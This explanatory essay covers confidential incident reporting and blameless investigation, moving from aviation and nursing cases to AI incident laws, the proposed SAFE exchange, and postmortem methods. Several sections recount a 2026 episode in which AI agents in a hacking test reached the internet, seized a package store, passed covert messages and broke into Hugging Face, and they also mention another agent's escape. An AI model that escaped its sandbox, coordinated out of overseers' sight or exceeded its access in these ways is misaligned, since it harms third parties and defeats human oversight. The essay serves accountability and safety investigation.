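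Article 14 of the EU's Regulation 996/2010, which applied in Britain at the time, has much the same test. It also protects draft reports and records that reveal who gave evidence. If a court allows disclosure, only the strictly necessary data may be disclosed, and governments may limit the cases in which a court can allow disclosure.

The judges refused to release Hill's statements, and one wrote that it was "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order their disclosure. Disclosure would make future witnesses less candid. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel people to answer and has no clear practice of cautioning them first. The police could interview Hill under caution themselves, and apparently had already done so.

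But the court did release the film. The law requires airlines to carry voice recorders, whereas someone had chosen to fit these cameras for leisure and commercial reasons, apparently to supply footage for a broadcast. The judges therefore doubted that disclosure would stop other pilots from filming. The British Airline Pilots Association had argued that it might, and its worry was reasonable because pilots can leave a voluntary camera at home. The court also withheld reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical state, for reasons it kept confidential.

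A balancing test of this kind compares a visible benefit, such as evidence about eleven deaths, with harm to future investigations. The Shoreham judges thought it obvious that disclosure would deter witnesses. In a Canadian case they discussed, *Société Air France v NAV Canada* (2010), an appeal court upheld a judge's order to release a cockpit voice recording and noted that the judge had seen no evidence of such an effect.

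### Fixed rules and safe spaces

US law applies no balancing test to NTSB reports. Section 1154(b) of title 49 bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a court threw out such a report along with parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

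The bar covers the Board's own report, which gives its view of the probable cause. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports. A bereaved family can therefore put the measurements and inspection results before a court, but must prove the cause itself. A court may also give a litigant an unpublished cockpit recording if a fair trial requires it, but must then restrict the recording's use to that case.

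American hospitals have a similar protection for their own analyses. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send accounts and analyses of errors to specialist bodies called patient safety organizations. These documents become "patient safety work product", which litigants generally cannot obtain. The patient's medical record and other original records remain unprotected, even if the hospital sends in copies. In a criminal case, a judge can allow disclosure of work product after examining it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

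England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body offers witnesses a "safe space", which Parliament put into law in the Health and Care Act 2022. The investigators may not disclose what they learn in confidence except in limited circumstances, such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. Others can ask the High Court for the material, and the court applies a balancing test much like aviation's. These rules protect the investigators' material, but a hospital can still discipline a doctor on evidence it gathers itself.

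### The nurse who reported her own error

Keeping investigators' files closed does not stop prosecutors who have other evidence. On 26 December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was supposed to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, the sedative Versed before a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but the cabinet was searching by generic names, so the brand name Versed did not appear. She used an override to search a wider range of drugs and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including the breathing muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial. Murphey died the next day.

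Vaught admitted the mistake to colleagues as soon as she learned of it. The hospital dismissed her, reached a settlement with Murphey's family and did not report the error to the authorities, although it was required to. The county medical examiner, unaware of the drug, attributed the death to natural causes. The facts came out in late 2018, after an anonymous tip brought federal inspectors to the hospital. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

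Reason's advice to judge each act separately is useful here. Vaught said that nurses at the hospital routinely used overrides at the time because of technical problems with its medicine cabinets. If so, a comparable nurse would probably have used one too. The prosecution emphasised what she did next. Vecuronium comes as a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid. It is much less clear that a comparable nurse would have missed both this difference and the warning on the cap. One of Lorenzo and colleagues' films showed staff giving medicine to the wrong nursing-home resident, and 72.9% of the classifications of that act were at-risk, the category between honest error and recklessness. Nobody died in the films, though, and a death might have changed some answers.

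The American Nurses Association and other professional bodies warned that the prosecution would make staff hide their mistakes. Fear probably does have this effect in general. Of the 15 laboratory workers interviewed for *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, 12 worked where people reported only serious incidents, and blame was among the most common reasons. One described a colleague who got drops of a sample containing HIV in their eyes and hesitated to tell the supervisor because they were afraid of being scolded. The interviewer recruited these workers from her own contacts, so the proportions may not be typical.

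No one knows how many error reports the Vaught verdict prevented. Any fall in hospitals' error reports after March 2022 could also reflect fewer errors or Covid's disruption of hospital work. Researchers can survey nurses about whether the case made them less willing to report, but the answers may not match what nurses do after a real mistake.

An anonymous tip, not Vaught's own report, brought in the federal inspectors, but that may be little comfort to a nurse deciding whether to speak up. The case helped change the law in at least one state, Kentucky, which in 2024 gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution over unintended harm, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

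### Who benefits and who decides

The Vaught case lends some support to the complaint that protection shields the powerful. The nurse lost her licence and was convicted of a crime, while prosecutors charged neither the hospital nor its managers. Aviation has an imbalance too. *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, published by the private pilots' association AOPA, points out that manufacturers routinely take part in NTSB investigations and comment on the final report, while pilots and their families rarely can and seldom see the evidence until the NTSB has finished.

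Defenders of protection can answer that it mainly covers testimony and analysis. The underlying records stay open to the courts, and families can use the NTSB's factual reports against a manufacturer. Regulation 376/2014 also protects staff against their employers. But open records help only if outsiders know there is something to look for. Vanderbilt kept its error out of public view for months by failing to report it, without needing a confidentiality law.

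Injured people and bereaved families also have a right to know what happened. Investigators can meet much of that right by publishing the facts without names, and Regulation 996/2010 requires them to inform victims and relatives before they inform the public. Sometimes families want the evidence itself. After a jury acquitted Hill of manslaughter in 2019, the coroner investigating the Shoreham deaths asked the High Court for the cockpit film and other protected material. The court refused in 2022 because it saw no credible sign that the AAIB's investigation had been incomplete or flawed. Refusing on that ground is a reasonable way to protect future investigations, but it will not satisfy a family that distrusts the investigators.

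Dekker objects that people with their own positions and interests decide which acts are honest mistakes and which are offences, so an investigator cannot simply find culpability in an act. A manager who applied Reason's questions to the engineer who switched off logging would also be judging his own deadline. In the 1990s British Airways promised not to discipline staff who reported incidents, except where someone had taken a risk that, "in the Company's opinion", no reasonably prudent employee would have taken.

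Someone still has to decide, and if an organisation refuses, a prosecutor may decide instead. A better reply to Dekker is to give the decision, or part of it, to people who have less at stake. James Reason would ask peers of the person involved. EU law involves staff representatives and an outside body, and at Shoreham judges made the decision about disclosure. British Airways took a different approach when it began scanning its flight recorders for unsafe flying. If an event looked serious enough, a pilots' union representative discussed it with the crew, and management did not learn their names.

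## Building reporting channels for AI companies

An engineer at an AI company who is willing to admit a mistake needs someone outside her chain of command to tell. Pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA since 1976. AI companies must now by law report their worst incidents to governments, and in August 2026 a group of technology firms proposed a confidential exchange that would also accept reports of near misses. Both the legal requirements and the proposed exchange depend mainly on companies reporting themselves.

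*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) breaks the design of a reporting channel into seven dimensions and applies them to reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column of the table shows how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fits these dimensions.

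| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff report to NASA |
| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the danger went | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
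| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database |

A reporting system's other design choices depend on whether it is meant for learning or accountability, because people need to report candidly for others to learn from a failure, but no one can be held accountable without being named. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals, and suggest that a country may need a separate system for each.

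### Who reports, and to whom

A company's automated monitoring finds only some of its failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms never appear in a developer's logs, and only the person affected can report them.

Two people who see the same event may know different things about it. Wei and Heim describe a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. In July 2026, Hugging Face had its server logs and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so a channel open only to developers would have missed the server logs.

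Outside researchers also find flaws in AI models, but they risk legal trouble for probing them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers therefore keep quiet, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper calls for developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company it concerns. In 1974, United's warning about the Dulles approach never reached TWA because aviation had no such body.

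Anyone can send a report to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. These collections give outsiders a rough picture of what goes wrong, but Wei and Heim point out that they often lack the information needed to learn from an event. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and a volunteer who has only read a news story can't supply an agent's transcript. Eight of the nine industries have other reporting systems besides independent databases.

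The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, while MedWatch, the American drug-safety system, has one main channel with several forms. There is a good case for at least two channels for AI, because a victim will usually want someone to act against the company, while an engineer reporting her own mistake wants a promise that she won't be penalised.

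Separate channels can still share a format. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would set the minimum contents of an AI incident report. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the draft leaves open the harder questions of who should run a reporting system and which events people should report.

### What the law requires

Sidhu and colleagues compare the legal definitions and find that most cover only harm that has already happened. The table lists the main compulsory duties. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

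| Law | Events | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation |
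| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | Set by each country |
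| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign. It requires reports "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines in days. The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that will also require annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison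 Foerster describes the audit requirement as a first among the states in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits might uncover incidents that companies never reported.

Whether California's law covered the attack on Hugging Face is debatable. Nobody died and the damage was far less than $1 billion, so the attack could qualify only under the clause about deceiving the developer. That clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking of a test target, not evasion of OpenAI's own monitoring, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the agents' conduct would have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to decide whether it did.

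The same clause is the main way a near miss could become reportable in California or New York. If OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through an ordinary software flaw, without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI had stopped them before they touched anyone else's systems, neither state's law would have required a report. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

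They also ask when repeated failures count as one incident. Suppose a company fails to report 80 qualifying escapes, all from the same flaw in its test environment. The maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $1 million if that counts as one violation and $80 million if it counts as 80. Anyone comparing two companies' incident totals needs to know how each company counted repeated failures.

### When the clock starts

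A reporting deadline does little if the company decides when it starts. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI found this in August while reviewing 50 petabytes of data on past activity. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Australia learned of it on 10 September from an email to a public mailbox.

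The delay after discovery was therefore between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI identified the breach. Any delay in that range would have broken a 72-hour rule, but it would have broken a 15-day rule only if OpenAI had identified the breach before 26 August. The duties in the table require companies to report to regulators and emergency officials. None requires a company to tell the victim, although data protection law or a contract may.

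On 13 October Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised the company would alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred, but he gave no deadline. He admitted that OpenAI should have told Australia much sooner. He also said some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once.

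In aviation, the airline reports an event first and the explanation comes later. A rule for AI companies could likewise require a short notice as soon as staff have good reason to suspect unauthorised access, and a fuller report later. Some of these notices would be false alarms, and a government office would need enough staff to read them all.

### Employees who go outside the company

All these laws rely on a company to recognise an incident and admit it. Whistleblower protection helps when a company does neither. Under SB 53, companies that train the largest models may not retaliate against certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The biggest developers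 must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors every quarter.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In late May, for example, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages. An infrastructure engineer on such a team might not qualify. A safety researcher might, but in May the messages probably looked more like a curiosity than a threat to 50 lives. Either could use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It doesn't cover many other problems that a safety investigator would want to hear about.

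The European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel that accepts anonymous reports. Contracts can also discourage reporting. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

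Whistleblower laws solve a different problem from ASRS. A whistleblower usually accuses someone else, and the law forbids an employer from punishing her for speaking. If she reports her own error, the employer may still be able to discipline her for the error. Whoever approved restarting OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July could not count on SB 53 to protect their job if they came forward. The protection that fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for in August could also leave employees open to discipline for errors they report.

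### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A voluntary system could collect what these laws leave out. In late July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops open security tools. On 4 August its members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange would collect reports in confidence, look for recurring failures and publish ways to prevent them.

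Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An operator would therefore have to report such an event even if its agent believed it was inside a simulation, which is sensible because investigators often need to explain that belief.

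Certain near misses are reportable too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that these would be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes accounts of agents that probe a boundary and fail. Krell also said that the usual system for reporting software vulnerabilities fits agents badly. When an agent misuses access it should never have had, there may be no faulty code to patch.

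According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the evidence to preserve could include prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, logs, settings, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, approvals, and a complete timeline. The approvals would capture some of the human decisions that agent transcripts leave out. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined a safeguard the company relied on.

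Axios and Cybersecurity Dive reported the draft's deadlines. The last column applies them to the July attack, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked the break-in to its models.

| Deadline | What the member must do | Date in the July case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organisations | 20 July or soon after |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 23 July |
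| Four business days | Send the exchange a first confidential report | 24 July |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints | 19 August |
| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs | 18 October |

These deadlines would not have sped up OpenAI's first public statement, which came on 21 July. They would have made more difference to Australia, if OpenAI had joined.

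There is no public sign that the exchange has begun to collect reports. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over the Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September, and the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists the exchange as a request for comments. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported more than 100 member companies in October, including Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

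### How it compares with aviation

The proposers cite ASRS as their model, but they confuse it with accident investigation. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents, but ASRS excludes accidents. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that runs an agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to a flight recorder, but flight recorders go to the NTSB, not to NASA, which runs ASRS. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has already done harm, so the nearest equivalent in aviation would be an accident, for which a pilot gets no waiver of penalties.

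The draft offers no waivers. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". This is fair to victims, who never agreed to give up those rights, but it means that a plaintiff could ask a court for the report a company sent to the exchange and the supporting evidence it kept. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve its logs anyway, so the new risk comes from the candid analysis, which lawyers could otherwise have discouraged anyone from writing down.

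Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share. Security teams routinely warn each other about outside attackers, but the exchange would ask them to describe misconduct by their own employers.

The exchange also lacks an independent public body like NASA, which runs aviation's reporting system. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that the proposal relies on the participating organisations and admits governments only as observers without control. He would like public bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories and distribute the lessons. He also argues that a company should be able to correct errors in a report about itself, but should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Otherwise, a company could use the draft's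 exception for "legal" constraints to avoid the 30-day report, because its lawyers can nearly always find such a constraint.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who replied to Accascina, raised a harder problem, which is that an AI company gains very little by reporting a near miss if it thinks the incident will stay secret. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray into forbidden airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, which is partly why pilots value the waiver. Nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents in this way. Flores mentions ROME, an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers disclosed its escape in passing in a long technical paper, and by his account the press didn't pick it up for months.

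The biggest difference is who files the report. A pilot reports his own mistake to NASA, and his airline never sees the report. A company's report would pass through its managers, lawyers and communications staff within four business days, and they might remove an engineer's remark that she took the alert for noise. So even a well-run exchange between companies would be more like an airline's required notification to the NTSB than like ASRS, and engineers would still need a channel of their own.

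### One pilot among hundreds of thousands, one laboratory among five

Accascina once reported to NASA that he had flown through a corner of controlled airspace in California after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions. NASA can publish a report like that in useful detail because many pilots could have written it, but an AI company's report is much harder to anonymize.

The source of a report is easier to identify when there are fewer possible sources. If any of 400,000 pilots could have filed a report, and each detail in it rules out half the remaining pilots, it takes 19 details to identify the one who filed it (2^19 is about 524,000). If the report came from one of five frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, three such details are enough to identify the laboratory (2^3 is 8). Even without any details, a guess has a one in five chance of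 being right, or one in four if the guesser is a rival laboratory that can rule itself out.

Details of a real incident can also identify the company. After July 2026, a reader who learned that agents had left messages for one another in a store of software packages could recognize the company from that detail alone. An editor could write "an internal service" instead, but then other companies wouldn't know to check their own package stores.

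The simplest remedy is to delay publication. If the exchange waited a year to publish a report, readers would find it harder to match it with a rumour or a news story. But they would still have only five laboratories to choose from, and the warning would arrive late. OpenAI's agents first reached outside systems on 26 May and were inside Hugging Face about six weeks later, so a report on the first event delayed by even three months would have come after the second.

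Pooling means publishing a lesson only after several laboratories have reported the same failure. If the exchange waited for reports from three of the five, each laboratory would have a 60% chance of being one of them, but none would stand out, so pooling would spread the embarrassment more than it would hide anyone's identity. Pooling can also be very slow. Suppose a particular failure happens at random at each laboratory, on average once every two years. After the first report, the wait for a second laboratory to report it averages 6 months, and the wait for a third averages another 8. The remaining two laboratories would be warned an average of 14 months after the exchange first learned of the danger, when three laboratories had already had the failure.

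The exchange could instead accept reports from companies that use AI agents as well as from developers. Thousands of banks, hospitals and software firms run agents built on other companies' models, so a report from "a company using an AI agent" could come from any of them. Ordinary de-identification would work well for these businesses. It would do much less for failures in training or internal testing, where only a developer could have been involved.

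Reports could also go to a holder that the law bars from enforcement and protects from subpoenas. The holder could know which laboratory had filed a report, question its staff, and then publish only a test or a recommended setting, without describing the incident. Outsiders would have to trust its judgment, because they could not check the recommendation against the facts. The holder might also learn that one laboratory kept losing control of its agents and be unable to tell a regulator. Legislators could make an exception for imminent danger, as England's healthcare investigators have for serious and continuing risks to patients, but each exception gives a company's lawyers another reason to advise against reporting. Legislators would also have to pass the law, and Flores doubts that they would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes.

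It may be better to conceal which engineer wrote a report than which company it came from. In the American railways' close-call system, the team that reviews a report knows which railway it came from but not who wrote it. An outside body could protect the staff of each AI company in the same way. Small numbers are a problem here too. If only eight people were on duty on the night of an alert, a manager who wanted to know which of them had reported it could probably work it out. De-identification would therefore need the support of a rule against punishing honest mistakes.

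Lawmakers could give the company itself the same protection that American hospitals have for their error analyses. A court could not use the company's report to the exchange as evidence, but it could still use the logs and transcripts. Without the report, victims would have to build their case from the raw records, which is slow and expensive. They would also need to know that they had a case, so this arrangement is fair only if the company has to tell them promptly what happened.

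From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly anonymised and aggregated summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If it describes the incidents in enough detail to learn from, readers will often be able to guess the company, but engineers elsewhere won't know what to check in their own systems if it gives only a total.

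## Interviewing people and reconstructing events without blame

Preserved logs and confidential reports each show an investigator part of what happened. For the rest, she has to rely on the memories of people who already know how the event ended. Knowing the outcome changes what they remember and how others judge them.

### Taking the first account

The investigator should ask everyone involved to write down what they remember as soon as possible, alone, before they discuss it with colleagues or read the chat logs. She dates each account and never edits it. If someone later remembers more, or corrects a time after seeing a log, she files that as a second account with its own date. Keeping the two separate shows what people remembered unaided and what they picked up afterwards. The early account may not be the more accurate one, since a person who has been up all night can easily muddle the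 order of events.

Memory is easy to alter. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students a short film of a car crash, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the "smashed" group and 7 of the "hit" group said they had seen broken glass, though the film contained none. An engineer who has spent a week reading news stories about rogue AI has been exposed to far more suggestion than a single verb in a question.

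In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's work to recommend an order of questioning. The witness first tells the whole story without interruption or documents. The investigator then tells it back to check that she has understood. Together they pick out the moments when the witness made a decision or came to see the situation differently, and go through each in detail. The investigator brings out the logs only at this stage, because a witness who sees them at the start tends to explain them instead of remembering what happened.

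At each of these moments, open questions work best, such as "What were you looking at?", "What did you expect to happen next?" and "What else were you trying to get done?" "Why did you ignore the alert?" is a poor question, because the investigator who asks it is assuming that the witness noticed the alert, understood it and chose to do nothing. If the witness's answer conflicts with a log, the investigator keeps both versions, because the difference may show that a screen was misleading or a clock was wrong.

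### Building the timeline

The investigator should give every timeline entry a source and mark whether it is an automatic record, a message written at the time, a later memory or her own inference. Many entries also need two times, one for the event and one for when somebody learned of it. Agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package store, Artifactory, on 26 June, but the company's responders found the evidence on 5 July. With only the first date, a reader could think that staff had knowingly left the agents in control for nine days. Most entries in OpenAI's published event table give only the time of the event, because the company reconstructed the events from logs afterwards.

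The entry should also name the people or team who knew something. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. One internal team had noticed it. A review has to establish whether anyone who could have stopped the tests also knew, and "OpenAI knew" doesn't show that.

Blame often enters a timeline through its adjectives. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *What Happened*, a blog post on the incident, OpenAI patches and rebuilds the server but then makes the "utterly insane move of letting the models continue training". The same event could go into a timeline like this:

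| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 7 July 2026, hour not published |
| Event | OpenAI approved restarting its experiments, and cybersecurity tests resumed |
| State of the system | Responders had rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, removed the shared credential and blocked the known route to administrator control |
| What the response leaders knew | The agents' message board and its significance were "not apparent" to them, by OpenAI's later account |
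| Sources | Wijk and colleagues for the approval, OpenAI for the rest |
| Not established | Who gave the approval, and whether they had heard about the agents' messages |

The new entry is no less critical of OpenAI. It still records the decision, but replaces "insane", which nobody can check, with a question that someone could answer. It also corrects "training" to "tests", which is how OpenAI describes the work that resumed on 7 July.

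### Hindsight

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment. Students read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, followed by four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was without knowing which had happened. Fischhoff told each of four other groups, of about 20 students each, that a different outcome had happened. He then asked them how likely all four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

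Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, was 21% among students who weren't told the outcome and 38% among those told the Gurkhas had won. Groups told different outcomes also disagreed about which facts in the passage were relevant.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and in a third he asked them to guess what uninformed students would say. Their estimates were still too high both times, so telling a review panel to ignore hindsight probably achieves little. Witnesses have the same trouble recalling their own past opinions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When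 the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember being more confident than they had been about events they believed had happened.

In an incident review, hindsight affects which facts people collect as well as how they judge them. A reviewer who knows about the attack on Hugging Face will search the records for agents' messages and find the observation of late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July. The staff on duty saw each of these among whatever else was happening that day. Listed together, they look like a series of warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes them that way.

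A fair reviewer would therefore also collect the alerts that turned out to be harmless. Suppose on-call staff got 200 alerts a month from hacking tests and 199 were harmless. Someone who advised letting a test continue would nearly always have been right. If the remaining case was harmful enough, letting tests continue could still have been a bad rule, but the fault would lie in the rule and not in the person who followed it. OpenAI's report describes the alert of 27 June but doesn't give the number of similar alerts.

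In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff found that people showed less hindsight bias after considering how a different result could have come about. A review panel could write down how the 7 July restart might have passed without incident before judging it.

### The blameless review

Software companies have a routine for this kind of inquiry, usually called a blameless postmortem. John Lunney and Sue Lueder describe Google's version, the best known, in *Postmortem Culture* (2016), a chapter of the company's book on keeping its services running. A postmortem is a written record of an incident, its impact, the staff's response, its causes and the work that should stop it recurring. Its writers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

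Google advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Its examples include any loss of data, an outage above a set length, an on-call engineer having to intervene, and a failure that monitoring missed. Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for one. Senior engineers review the draft to check whether the authors collected the key data and examined the causes in enough depth. The team then shares it as widely as possible. Google's sample postmortem gives each repair an owner and a tracking number. It also has a section on where the team got lucky, which is a useful way to record how an incident could have been worse.

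By these criteria, the outage of 4 July would have required a postmortem, because engineers had to intervene. The alert of 27 June might not have, since nothing had broken and the staff left the test running. A company that wants to learn from near misses would need to add a criterion for them, such as an AI agent bypassing a restriction.

Many teams look for causes with the "five whys", a method from Toyota. Taiichi Ohno's example in *Toyota Production System* (1988) is a machine that stopped because a fuse blew. The fuse blew because a bearing was short of oil. Asking why again led to a worn oil pump, and then to the lack of a strainer, which had let metal scraps into the pump. Replacing the fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but fitting a strainer dealt with the cause.

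The 5 Whys method works less well when several things had to go wrong together. If someone asks why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one answer is that they could reach the internet. They could reach it because Artifactory relayed their requests, which it did because it had flaws that nobody knew about. This chain leads to better network security. Another answer is that the agents would not give up on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. This leads to the design of the test. A third answer is that nobody stopped the agents, which leads to monitoring and escalation. Alan Card objects in *The Problem with '5 Whys'* (2017) that the method pushes people down one such path and treats whatever is at the end as the root cause.

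Other methods, such as the AcciMap, show several chains of causes together. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the AcciMap in the 1990s. Investigators draw the contributing causes on a chart with separate levels for government, regulators, company management, staff and the work itself. They link the causes with arrows, so a missed alert at the bottom can connect to a budget decision near the top. This takes much longer than asking "why?" five times and isn't worth the time for a simple failure such as a blown fuse. If the chart is crowded, investigators may not be able to tell from it what to fix first.

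The levels also help answer a common objection to blameless reviews, that they can leave management decisions unexamined. The engineers who write a postmortem can assign themselves a software repair, but they usually cannot make their chief executive postpone a release. Google's assumption that everyone did the right thing with what they knew protects on-call engineers from unfair blame, but it can end the inquiry too soon when applied to the executive who set the deadline. A blameless review can avoid this by treating the deadline like any other entry in the timeline and asking who set it, what they knew about the risks and what else they could have done.

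### The warnings before July

The agents' messages to one another began on 12 May with a request for a missing file. The table shows what OpenAI's staff could see between then and the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report and Wijk and colleagues.

| When in 2026 | Who | What they could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Not published |
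| 27 June | On-call responders | A scan of OpenAI's research network, which they traced to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders to the outage, and their leaders | An unauthorised user, signs of administrator control and add-ons that could run commands | Took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board from the working service |
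| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart | Not published | Allowed the experiments to resume |

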